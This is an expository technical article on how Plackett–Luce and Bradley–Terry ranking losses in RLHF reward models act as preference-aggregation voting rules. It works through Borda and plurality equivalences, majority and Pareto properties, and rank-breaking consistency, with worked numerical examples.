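# Plackett–Luce ranking losses as rules for aggregating preferences in reward learning

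## Background: fitting a reward to disagreeing people is a form of voting

A reward model is a function that assigns a number, the reward, to each response a language model might produce for a prompt. Developers fit the function to human judgments and then train the language model towards responses with high rewards, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the judgments are comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two responses or ranks several, because people recognise a good answer more easily than they can specify one. The Bradley–Terry (BT) model is the usual statistical model for pairs, and the Plackett–Luce (PL) model extends it to rankings. Fitting either model combines many people's judgments into a single set of rewards, and so a single ranking of the responses. When people disagree, the fitting acts as a voting rule, even if nobody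 intended it to.

### How comparisons become rewards

Under the BT model, the probability that response a beats response b depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(a) and r(b):

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. If a and b have equal rewards, a beats b with probability 50%, and if a's reward is higher by 0.85, the probability is about 70%. If we call exp(r(a)) the weight of a, then the probability that a beats b is a's share of their combined weight. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so we can scale the weights to sum to 1.

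The order of the rewards affects later training. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual second stage, in which developers maximise the reward while penalising drift from the starting model. In the idealised optimum, each response's old probability is multiplied by exp(βr) and rescaled, where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. A response with a higher reward always gains probability relative to one with a lower reward, and when β is large, even a small difference in reward shifts a lot of probability.

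In the statistical interpretation of BT, annotators judge quality on a single shared scale, with some noise. Suppose 70% of the labels favour a over b. Every annotator might be unsure and choose a seven times in ten, or seven annotators in ten might firmly prefer a while the other three firmly prefer b. The fitted rewards are the same in both cases, but only in the first does the gap of 0.85 measure anything like a shared degree of belief. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the second case is the normal one in alignment, because people's values differ, and that we should therefore judge the fit as we would a voting rule, by the properties of its outcome.

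*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains an assistant for college applicants and asks its users, most of them from high-income families, whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most do not, so the fitted reward for mentioning the grant is low. This spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives the minority of information they need. The users made no mistakes in answering, and more data from the same users would not help.

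The disagreement can also lie between written criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then tested the models on prompts written to trick an assistant into harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness labels gave the harmful answer the higher reward on 52.4% of these prompts, and the model trained on the harmlessness labels did so on 3.7%. Training on both sets of labels gave 25.1%. That figure is a compromise between two principles, and it came out of a loss function and a mixture of data. (The two criteria covered separate sets of pairs, so the experiment does not tell us precisely which voting rule was at work.)

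### Voters, profiles and the properties one might ask for

A voter, from here on, is a person or a written principle whose ranking of the responses is part of the data, and a profile is the collection of all voters' rankings. Take three voters and four responses:

- Voters 1 and 2 rank a first, then b, c, d.
- Voter 3 ranks b first, then c, d, a.

Sorting the responses by fitted reward gives the collective order. What should that order look like?

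The weakest requirement is Pareto optimality (PO), which says that if every voter ranks one response above another, the first must have the higher learned reward. All three voters put b above c and c above d, so PO requires r(b) > r(c) > r(d). It does not determine where a ranks. Unanimity is rare among real annotators, but Halpern and colleagues point out that every standard voting rule satisfies PO in the classical setting, and a rule that violates it goes against a unanimous preference, the strongest signal a group can give.

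Other properties concern majorities. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. In the profile above, a beats each of b, c and d by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. Majority consistency requires that a response ranked first by more than half of the voters, as a is here, gets the highest reward. Such a response is always a Condorcet winner, but a Condorcet winner may lack a majority of first places. If three voters rank the responses a–b–c, b–a–c and c–a–b, each response has one first place, but a beats both of the others by two votes to one.

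Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) extends the idea from the winner to the whole ranking. If the majority's pairwise preferences form a ranking that the reward model can express, the learned rewards must produce that ranking. In the four-response profile, the majority ranking is a–b–c–d, so PMC determines the full ranking.

Sometimes there is no such ranking. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic three-voter example with colours: Ana ranks red–blue–green, Bob green–red–blue and Carla blue–green–red. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. There is no Condorcet winner, and neither PMC nor majority consistency constrains the result. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) states that, leaving tied votes aside, there must be a cycle of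 this kind whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

Two old voting rules give us reference points. The plurality score of a response is the number of voters who rank it first. The Borda score is the number of pairwise wins it collects over all voters' rankings, so with four responses a first place earns three wins, a second place two, a third place one and a last place none. For the profile of three voters:

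| Response | Wins over the others | Borda score | Plurality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 over b, 2 over c, 2 over d | 6 | 2 |
| b | 1 over a, 3 over c, 3 over d | 7 | 1 |
| c | 1 over a, 0 over b, 3 over d | 4 | 0 |
| d | 1 over a, 0 over b, 0 over c | 1 | 0 |

Two of the three voters rank response a first, so it wins under plurality. But the third ranks a last, and no voter ranks response b below second, so b wins under Borda.

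### Free rewards and linear rewards

The result of fitting a reward to these profiles depends on which rewards are allowed. With free rewards, the model can give each response any value, independently of the others. This is an idealisation, since a table of free rewards gives no information about a response that nobody has compared.

Real reward models have to score new text, so they compute the reward from features of the response. In the simplest version, rewards are linear. Each response has a known feature vector, and its reward is the inner product of that vector with a parameter vector shared by all responses. Halpern and colleagues describe one way to build such a model, which is to remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, hold the rest fixed and fit a linear layer on top. Many systems also train the features, so they fall somewhere between the two cases.

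Sharing parameters limits the rankings a reward model can produce. Suppose each response has a single feature, with value 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. Any linear reward then rises or falls steadily from a to c, so no parameter ranks b first. This is why PMC requires agreement with the majority's ranking only when the reward model can express it. Ge and colleagues proved that with linear rewards the BT fit can violate even PO. The rest of this section concerns free rewards.

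### The pairwise fit orders responses by Borda score

The pairwise fit chooses rewards by maximum likelihood under BT, using all pairs contained in the voters' rankings. With free rewards, it is equivalent to the Borda count if every pair is compared equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, for RLHF, that the fitted rewards then order the responses exactly by Borda score.

The proof is short. Let there be n voters, each of whom ranks all the responses, and let n(a, b) be the number who prefer a to b. The log-likelihood is the sum, over all ordered pairs, of n(a, b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)). It is concave, so at a finite maximum the derivative with respect to each reward is zero and nothing else needs checking. For r(a) this condition works out as

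Σ n(a, b) = n · Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)), with both sums over all b other than a.

The left side is response a's observed number of wins, which is its Borda score. The right side is its expected number of wins under the fitted model. So the fit adjusts the rewards until expected wins equal observed wins for every response.

We now add n/2, the expected number of wins for a against a copy of itself, to both sides. The right side becomes F(r(a)), where F(t) is n times the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all responses c, including a. F is strictly increasing and is the same function for every response, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

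In the profile of three voters, the fitted weights are about 0.32 for a, 0.50 for b, 0.14 for c and 0.03 for d. At these weights, the expected wins of a are 1.17 over b, 2.10 over c and 2.73 over d, which add up to its observed total of 6. The individual contests do not match, since a actually has two wins over each. Under the fitted model, a has a 39% chance of beating b, although two of the three voters prefer a. One number per response is not enough to reproduce all six contests, but maximum likelihood preserves each response's total wins.

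The result is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of expected and observed wins to Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments, and also find it in Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper and several later ones. Sports statisticians know it as the fact that BT reproduces the won–lost table when every pair of teams has played the same number of games, which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls "familiar".

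The proof relies on every pair of responses being compared equally often. If annotators see some pairs more often than others, F is no longer the same for every response, and a response can collect many wins just by being compared with weak ones. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproves the theorem from vote counts for public leaderboards of AI models, and warns that it may fail when pairs are compared unequally often. Complete rankings avoid the problem because each one contains every pair once.

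The likelihood must also have a maximum. If all voters ranked a first, the likelihood would keep rising as r(a) grew, and no finite reward would be best. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia give the exact condition for a maximum to exist in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*. For complete rankings, it requires a chain of wins from any response to any other. In the example, voter 3 completes these chains by ranking a last. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle the remaining cases by adding a small penalty on the squares of the rewards, which always makes the optimum finite and unique and preserves the Borda order.

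They also checked the theorem in a simulation where the alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for an alternative was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, half the population got twice the number and the other half got nothing. These divisive alternatives have the highest average utility, but they lose nearly every comparison in half the population, so their Borda scores are middling. The fitted utilities closely followed the Borda scores, not the average utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that every deterministic method working from such comparisons gets the order of average utilities wrong for some population, because a comparison carries no information about how much a voter cares. This is one reason to assess the fits by properties of rankings, such as PO and PMC, and not by the total welfare they produce.

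### Unanimity is safe, majorities are not

PO follows because, if every voter ranks a above b, a gets at least one more win than b from each voter, so it has a higher Borda score and therefore a higher reward. Noothigattu and colleagues give a different argument that covers a wider class of models. Suppose a does better than b against every other response and in their direct contest, but the fit gives b the higher reward. Swapping the two rewards would raise the likelihood, so the original rewards cannot have maximized it.

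In the earlier example, the pairwise fit puts b first although two out of three voters rank a first, so it violates both majority consistency and PMC. With only three responses, the smallest profile that produces this violation has five voters. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use one in which two people rank red–green–blue and three rank blue–red–green. A majority ranks blue first, but red has the highest Borda score, with 7 to blue's 6 and green's 2.

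Noothigattu and colleagues sampled three-response datasets uniformly from those in which the majority preferences form a ranking, and the BT fit departed from that ranking in 16.6% of them. Working directly with Borda scores gives one sixth. Real disagreement is not uniformly distributed, so the figure shows only that the failures are not limited to a few unusual profiles.

Ge and colleagues remark that the earlier paper's results on majorities depend on comparing some pairs more often than others. That seems to us too strong for its main example, in which a beats b and c by 3 to 2 each and b beats c by 10 to 1. If every pair is compared 110 times in the same proportions, b has 144 wins and a has 132, so the fitted reward still ranks b above a, contrary to the majority ranking a–b–c.

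One can defend this outcome on the grounds that Borda rewards broad acceptability, as Halpern and colleagues describe it. In the profile of three voters, a is somebody's worst option and b is nobody's. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests, less favourably, that such losses may help to produce models that feel like "the safe average". We find the defence weaker than it looks, because the result also depends on which other responses are present. If c and d are removed from the profile, a beats b by two votes to one, even though no voter's view of a or b has changed. In RLHF the other responses are usually samples from a language model, so chance can determine whether the majority's preference prevails.

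Some ways of collecting data avoid the problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and Condorcet winners when a single evaluator labels each pair. Developers also often replace a split vote with its majority label before fitting. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which orders responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, a wins three contests, b two, c one and d none, so the fit recovers the majority ranking. The ordinary pairwise fit overrides the majority because it takes the size of the margins into account, and b's unanimous wins over c and d count for more than a's narrow wins. Using every voter's full ranking unchanged brings those margins back into the data.

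Full rankings also contain information that the pairwise fit doesn't use. The fit depends only on the counts n(a, b), and different profiles can have the same counts. If one voter ranks a–b–c and another ranks c–b–a, every pair is tied at one vote each. The same is true if the two rankings are b–a–c and c–a–b. The pairwise fit gives all three responses equal rewards in both cases, although b has no first place in the first profile and one in the second. The PL model can distinguish these profiles because it builds a ranking from the top, choosing one response at a time. The question is whether fitting whole rankings this way still protects unanimous preferences, and whether it stops the fit from overriding majorities.

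## How a ranked list enters the likelihood

The PL model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The voter picks a favourite from the whole list, then a favourite from what is left, and so on until one response remains. At each stage, the probability of picking a response is its weight divided by the total weight of the responses still in play. For K responses y₁, …, y_K, listed from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is the product over the stages:

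The Plackett–Luce model assigns a ranked list of K items the probability P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K) = ∏ exp(r(y_j)) / (exp(r(y_j)) + exp(r(y_{j+1})) + … + exp(r(y_K))), where r(y_j) is the reward of item y_j and the product runs over j from 1 to K.

Suppose the rewards of a, b, c and d are 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the scaled weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Voter 3 in the earlier profile ranks b first, then c, d and a.

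| Stage | In play | Total weight | Pick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | 1.0 | b | 0.30 |
| 2 | a, c, d | 0.7 | c | 0.29 |
| 3 | a, d | 0.5 | d | 0.20 |
| 4 | a | 0.4 | a | 1 |

The product is about 0.017. The same rewards give the ranking a–b–c–d a probability of 0.133, the highest of the 24 possible orders. Since the last pick is certain, many papers, including *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), stop the product at K − 1. This doesn't change the value, but keeping the last stage simplifies the algebra below.

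With K = 2 there is only one uncertain stage, and the formula reduces to the BT model.

The Plackett–Luce model rests on Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of picking one response over another do not depend on which others are available. Near-duplicate responses are the usual counterexample. Equivalently, the model adds independent Gumbel noise to each reward and sorts the responses by the noisy totals. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits this description to Yellott (1977).

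In *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, Hunter (2004) proves from the axiom that the probability that b finishes above c is the same whatever else is on the list. Here it is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%, whether the voter ranks two responses or four. Lists of different lengths can therefore go into one likelihood.

### Whole rankings, top places and favourites

The loss for one ranking is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the product becomes a sum with one term per stage. The number of terms that remain in the loss depends on what the annotator recorded.

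- If the record is the whole ranking, the loss is Σ [log(exp(r(y_j)) + … + exp(r(y_K))) − r(y_j)], with j from 1 to K − 1. Only the certain last stage contributes nothing.
- If it is the top s places, the sum has the same terms but stops at j = s. The stages from s + 1 onwards drop out.
- If it is the favourite only, the loss is log(exp(r(y₁)) + … + exp(r(y_K))) − r(y₁). Every stage after the first drops out.

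In the example, the three uncertain stages add 1.20, 1.25 and 1.61 to the loss, so it is 4.07 for the whole ranking, 2.46 for the top two places and 1.20 for the favourite alone. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, write all three cases as one formula with a cutoff that can differ from list to list.

When a voter ranks only the top few responses, the likelihood omits the later stages but keeps the unranked responses in its denominators. If a voter names only b and c as the top two, a and d still appear in both denominators, because b and c won against them. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this from a complete ranking of a subset, where the voter never saw the other items and the denominators leave them out. It reports that statistical packages tend to support one type or the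 other. In reward modelling, if an annotator picks the best three of nine responses and the code treats this as a complete ranking of three, the fit loses the information that the other six were worse.

Some records don't fit any of the three forms. For example, an annotator might sort responses into good, middling and bad without ordering them inside each group. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (2020) covers this general case, where the likelihood is the sum of the PL probabilities of all rankings consistent with the groups. Computing that sum directly is impractical, since a single group of 20 has 20! internal orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Top-s records don't require this computation because their only unordered group is at the bottom, where the probabilities of the internal orders sum to 1.

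### The gradient compares each pick with its probability

To fit the rewards we need the derivative of the log-probability. For a response a, each stage with a in play contributes

(1 if the voter picks a at this stage, otherwise 0) − (weight of a) / (total weight in play).

The second term is the softmax probability of a at that stage. So each stage raises the reward of the response the voter picked and lowers the rewards of the others in play, each in proportion to its probability. For the ranking b–c–d–a and the weights above, the contributions are:

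| Response | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.40 | −0.57 | −0.80 | 0 | −1.77 |
| b | +0.70 | out | out | out | +0.70 |
| c | −0.20 | +0.71 | out | out | +0.51 |
| d | −0.10 | −0.14 | +0.80 | out | +0.56 |

With a favourite-only record the gradient is just the first column, and with a top-two record it is the first two columns.

The table also shows that a response can lose far more from a single ranking than it can gain. It gains at most 1, since the voter picks it only once, but it may be passed over at every stage before the last. The loss per stage also grows as the list empties, because each remaining response takes a larger share of the total. In the pairwise fit with K responses, the limits are equal, since the top response can gain up to K − 1 from its pairs and the bottom one can lose up to K − 1.

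### The condition at the maximum

Now let n voters each rank all m responses. As in the pairwise fit, the log-likelihood is concave, so we only need to set every derivative to zero. Every voter picks a exactly once, which means that the observed picks of a add up to n. The softmax probabilities of a, summed over all voters and over all stages with a in play, must therefore also add up to n. Dividing both sides by the weight of a, written w(a), gives

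n / w(a) = Σ_v [1/W_v(1) + 1/W_v(2) + … + 1/W_v(p)],

where the sum runs over the voters v, p is the place of a in voter v's ranking, and W_v(t) is the total weight still in play when voter v makes pick t. The stage at which the voter picks a counts, and so does the certain last stage. A voter who ranks a last therefore contributes m terms, of which the final one is 1/w(a).

Hunter gives the condition in a slightly different form, counting only the rankings in which a is not last and leaving out the final stage, where only one item remains and the choice is certain. For every voter who ranks a last, this removes 1/w(a) from both sides, so the solutions are the same. Hunter's algorithm starts from any positive weights, computes the sums, uses the condition to get new weights from them, and repeats.

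In the pairwise fit, responses have different numbers of observed wins, and the same function converts wins into rewards for all of them. Here the observed side of the equation is n for every response, so all the information is in the sums, whose terms depend on which other responses had not yet been ranked. The Borda argument therefore does not apply to longer lists. Han and Xu make a similar point about the derivative. For pairs, it separates into an expected part that depends only on the rewards and an observed part that depends only on the outcomes, but for longer lists the expected part also depends on the ranking.

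The smallest example is the pair of profiles that the pairwise fit could not tell apart. In the first, one voter ranks a–b–c and the other c–b–a. By symmetry a and c have the same weight x, and b has 1 − 2x. Both voters rank b second, so each contributes 1 + 1/(1 − x) to its sum:

2 / (1 − 2x) = 2 · [1 + 1/(1 − x)].

The solution is x ≈ 0.29, which leaves 0.41 for b. In the second profile (b–a–c and c–a–b), a and b swap roles, so a gets 0.41 and the others get 0.29 each. The full-ranking PL fit therefore distinguishes the two profiles. In both, the winner is the response that nobody ranks first, which may be surprising because the model builds each ranking from the top. It wins because the other two responses each have a last place, which lowers their values more than their first place raises them.

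A similar effect may be visible in Hunter's data from the 2002 NASCAR season. Tony Stewart and Rusty Wallace both drove in all 36 races. Stewart had the better average place, 12.6 against 13.2, so a Borda count over those races would put him ahead. The PL fit puts Wallace ahead, with a reward of 2.06 against Stewart's 1.83. A few finishes near the back of the field by Stewart would be enough to produce this, though Hunter does not give the individual results. The standard errors are about 1, so the data do not establish that Wallace was the stronger driver. Used as a voting rule, PL would still rank Wallace above Stewart, because it orders candidates by their fitted rewards.

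This algebra does not assume that the voters share a scale of quality, but the usual statistical interpretation does. In *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, Nagpal (2025) explains one way that interpretation can fail. The PL likelihood has the same form as the partial likelihood of the Cox model, which medical statisticians use for survival times. Nagpal calls this connection little known, but Turner and colleagues trace it to a 1994 paper by Allison and Christakis. The Cox model assumes that the ratio between two items' hazards is constant over the whole range. Nagpal argues that polarising content violates this assumption, because some people rate it very high and others very low, and that the fit will then probably misestimate preferences. The warning seems right to us, but the order that the misestimated rewards produce still has to be derived from the maximum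 condition.

### When a finite maximum exists

For complete rankings, Hunter's condition is that the voters do not all rank the same group of responses above all the others. If they do, raising that group's rewards together always makes the data more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. Otherwise, a finite maximum exists, and it is unique once we scale the weights to sum to 1. The same chain-of-wins condition is also required for the pairwise fit.

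The likelihood can have a finite maximum even when all voters agree on the order of a pair, as in the earlier profile of three voters, where everyone ranks b above c and c above d. But there is no finite maximum when an item comes first or last in every ranking that includes it. Four of the 87 NASCAR drivers came last in every race they entered, and Hunter had to remove them before fitting the rest. This problem is more likely when the records contain only favourites, because a response that nobody picks has no wins and its reward falls without limit.

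Turner and colleagues illustrate two further failures with toy data. If A and B have each beaten the other once, and so have C and D, the data determine the ratio of weights within each pair but not the ratio between A and C. If A then beats C once, the fitted weights of C and D drop to zero relative to those of A and B.

They fix this by giving every item some wins and losses against an imaginary item of fixed weight. By default, each of these counts as half a comparison. This connects all the items and pulls their weights towards equality. The penalty on squared rewards mentioned earlier also works, and Fang and colleagues note that it corresponds to a Gaussian prior.

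Regularisation keeps the rewards finite, but their size then depends partly on the penalty. Suppose two voters rank a–b–c and a–c–b. Without a penalty, r(a) grows without bound. If we subtract 0.1 times the sum of the squared rewards from the log-likelihood, r(a) is about 2.4 above the other rewards. With 0.01, the gap is about 4.2. In both cases a comes first because the voters agree on it, but the developer's choice of penalty determines the size of the gap, which affects later training.

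For language models, the condition almost always fails if each response has its own free reward. Responses to different prompts are never ranked together, and a prompt with a single annotator has only one ranking, in which the top response beats all the others. Fang and colleagues explain that this disconnection is harmless when one shared function computes all the rewards, because that function can be learned from many local comparisons. The results for free rewards describe what happens when several voters rank the same responses. With one ranking per prompt, voters can still disagree, but their rankings interact only through the function's shared parameters.

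### Ranked lists in use

Surveys outside AI often have many people rank the same items, as voting theory assumes. Turner and colleagues use a dataset of 1,256 rankings of the same four items, derived from Netflix ratings, which includes all 24 possible orders. Another dataset they use has 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, of which 4,926 are distinct.

RLHF data usually has many lists and few voters per list. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, annotators ranked between 4 and 9 responses per prompt. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI then trained the reward model on the 6 to 36 pairs in each list rather than on the list as a whole. The early open models Starling 7B and 34B came closer to the formula above. Their lists had seven responses each, and Lambert reports that their developers used the PL-based loss that Zhu, Jordan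 and Jiao (2023) formalised in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, has about 64,000 lists of four responses, according to Fang and colleagues.

The more recent *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset. Its 3,603 annotators, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, were told to rank responses by their own preferences and to disregard what the company or other people might value. Each ranking is therefore something like a vote, whereas annotators are often told to apply the developer's standard.

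Other work from 2025 and 2026 applies the same likelihood to different objects. *ResponseRank* (2025) ranks comparisons rather than responses, from the strongest preference to the weakest, and uses the PL loss to teach the model how strong each preference is. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, uses favourite-only records, each with one good response and several bad ones. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model acts as the voter and ranks K short segments of a simulated agent's behaviour, where a segment's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps. The paper also mentions splitting each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs for a BT fit, which ignores that the pairs came from a single ranking.

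## Splitting a ranking into pairs

A developer who has ranked lists can use rank-breaking instead of the PL formula. Rank-breaking replaces each ranking with some or all of the pairwise comparisons it contains and fits BT to them as if they were independent. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues proposed it in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* as a faster way to estimate PL rewards, and asked which comparisons one can safely keep.

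They describe a breaking as a graph whose nodes are the places in a ranking, from first to last. A line between two places means that we keep the comparison between whichever responses occupy them. Voter 3's ranking b–c–d–a breaks up as follows:

| Breaking | Places compared | Comparisons kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full | every two places | b>c, b>d, b>a, c>d, c>a, d>a |
| Position-1 | first with every lower place | b>c, b>d, b>a |
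| Position-2 | second with every lower place | c>d, c>a |
| Position-3 | third with last | d>a |
| Adjacent | neighbours only | b>c, c>d, d>a |

The three position breakings share no comparisons, and together they make up the full breaking. If a voter ranks only the top two of the four, the breakings at positions 1 and 2 are still available and give five comparisons. In general, the top s places of a K-way list give s(2K − s − 1)/2 comparisons, a count that *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) uses.

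### Which breakings recover the true rewards

We assume for now that the rankings come from a PL model. A breaking is consistent if the fitted rewards approach the true ones as the number of rankings grows. Azari Soufiani and colleagues reduce consistency to a condition on each pair of items a and b. Among the comparisons of a and b that the breaking keeps, a must win with odds of w(a) to w(b), where w(a) and w(b) are the items' true weights.

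Every position-k breaking passes because the PL model builds a ranking in stages, one pick at a time. Just before a voter makes pick k, let R be the set of responses not yet picked and W(R) their total weight.

- If the voter has already picked a or b, this stage cannot produce a comparison between them.
- If both are in play, the voter picks a with probability w(a)/W(R), which records a win for a over b, and picks b with probability w(b)/W(R), which records the reverse. Any other pick records nothing about this pair.

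Averaged over all the ways the first k − 1 picks could have gone, the expected number of wins per voter is w(a) · C for a over b and w(b) · C for b over a, where C is the sum of P(R)/W(R) over all sets R that contain both responses. The expected share of these comparisons won by a is therefore w(a)/(w(a) + w(b)), which is also what BT predicts at the true weights. Expected and predicted wins agree for every pair, so all the derivatives of the expected log-likelihood are zero at the true rewards. Since the log-likelihood is concave, the true rewards maximise it.

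Adding up comparisons from several places preserves the odds, even if each place has its own weight, so the full breaking is also consistent. Han and Xu reach this result differently. They use a deliberately wrong model that treats comparisons from one list as independent, and prove that the version of it closest to a given PL model has the same rewards. *ResponseRank* relies on their result to interpret its listwise loss pair by pair.

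Adjacent breaking looks just as natural and is cheaper, since it keeps only K − 1 comparisons per list. It fails the test. Take three responses with true weights 0.6 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.1 for c. The PL formula gives the probability of each of the six rankings, and from these we can compute the odds in each kind of comparison:

| Pair | True odds | Odds when the two are neighbours | Odds when one is first and the other last |
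|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| a against c | 6.0 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| b against c | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

A first-against-last comparison exaggerates the gap between two responses, and a comparison of neighbours understates it. The full breaking contains both kinds in the right proportion. Adjacent breaking leaves out the first-against-last comparisons, so the fitted weights converge to about 0.55, 0.32 and 0.13 as we collect more rankings. The order is still correct in this example, but the differences in reward are too small. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that adjacent breaking is consistent only if all the true weights are equal.

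Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) prove in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* that a breaking is consistent for PL if and only if it is a union of position-k breakings. In other words, a consistent breaking that compares a position with any lower position must compare it with every lower position.

We have already seen why unions of position breakings are consistent. The proof that no other breaking is consistent goes by induction on the length of the list. A consistent breaking stays consistent when restricted to a run of consecutive places, so by the induction hypothesis it has the required form except perhaps in the comparison between first and last place. If that comparison were wrong, subtracting the position breakings would leave a consistent breaking that compares only first with last. But the last column of the table shows that such a breaking is inconsistent.

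A consequence is that only one pair of places is consistent by itself, namely the last two. (An example in the 2014 paper names the first two, which contradicts its own theorem. With the weights above, a beats b in the first two places with odds of 1.75 and in the last two with odds of exactly 2.)

Both papers estimate the weights by solving balance equations, not by maximum likelihood. In *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, Zhao and Xia (2018) prove the same characterisation for the likelihood fit that reward modelling uses. They also allow a different weight for each place in the ranking, as long as all the comparisons from that place share it.

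The characterisation depends on the distribution of the noise. Azari Soufiani and colleagues show that if the noise in each voter's utilities is normal instead of Gumbel, only the full breaking is consistent. So a developer who doubts the PL model has some reason to prefer the full breaking to a partial one.

### Why Khetan and Oh call full breaking inconsistent

*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) states that full rank-breaking is inconsistent, and that its error stays above zero even with unlimited data. It cites the 2014 paper for this, but that paper lists full rank-breaking as consistent.

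"Full" has different meanings in the two papers. Khetan and Oh use it for every comparison implied by a voter's report, which may contain much less than a ranking. When the report is a complete ranking, this is the full breaking described above, and there is no disagreement. Khetan and Oh say that pairwise methods achieve the best possible error rate on pairs, on choices of a favourite from K items and on complete K-way rankings. They also accept an earlier proof that equal weights work for top-s lists, up to a constant factor in the error.

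Splitting other partial orders into pairs can distort the odds. If an annotator sees three responses and marks only c as worst, this gives the pairs a>c and b>c. When a, b and c have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the annotator marks b as worst 21.7% of the time and a as worst 7.6% of the time. Only these reports compare a with b, so the pairs give odds of 2.8 that a beats b, while the true odds are 2. This breaking violates the rule because it compares first place with last but not with second.

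Khetan and Oh repair this by using only comparisons between a separator and the responses below it. A separator is a response whose exact place is known and which has at least one response below it. Suppose a voter reports that e is fourth of six, with a, b and d somewhere above it and c and f below. Eleven comparisons follow from this report, but only e>c and e>f are safe to use. The worst-of-three record has no separator, since nothing lies below the worst response.

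The selection restores consistency, and the data-driven weights then reduce the error. In a list of K responses, each comparison from a separator in place p gets weight 1/(K − p), so the weights of the K − p comparisons from one pick add up to 1. This makes sense because those comparisons all come from a single choice. For example, a voter who picks a favourite from nine responses produces eight comparisons, but they are not eight independent judgments.

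The selection sometimes leaves no pairs. This happens in the earlier case of responses sorted into good, middling and bad if each group has several members, because no response then has a known place in the ranking. In a companion paper, *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, Khetan and Oh (2016) instead compare whole groups, using the PL probability that all the good responses rank above all the rest. This probability is practical to compute only when the good group is small.

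In reward modelling, the warning applies to star ratings, groups, and any interface that asks for the worst response, if the developer turns these records into all the pairs they imply. Complete rankings are exempt.

### Breakings as voting rules

So far, all voters have had the same underlying preferences, and their rankings have differed only because of noise. We now let their underlying preferences differ, with unconstrained rewards and every voter ranking all the responses.

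The full breaking is then the pairwise fit, so it orders responses by Borda score. Han and Xu use average ranks to state the condition that observed and expected wins match.

Position-1 breaking gives a different rule. Let f(a) be the number of voters who rank a first. Each of them records a win for a over every other response, and nobody else records a win for a. So a has f(a) wins over b, b has f(b) wins over a, and the two meet f(a) + f(b) times. Try weights proportional to f. The predicted number of wins for a over b is

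(f(a) + f(b)) · f(a) / (f(a) + f(b)) = f(a),

which is the observed number. This holds for every pair, so these weights maximise the likelihood. The weight of a response is exactly its share of first places, and the order is the plurality order. (The best-of-K fit gives the same weights when everyone sees all the responses.)

The breakings can give very different results, for example when two voters rank a–b–c–d and one ranks b–c–d–a. A weight of 0 means that the reward falls without limit.

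| Breaking | a | b | c | d | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | a, b, then c and d tied |
| Positions 1 and 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0 | a and b tied, c, d |
| Full | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.03 | b, a, c, d |
| Full, with weights 1/(K − p) | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.05 | b, c, a, d |
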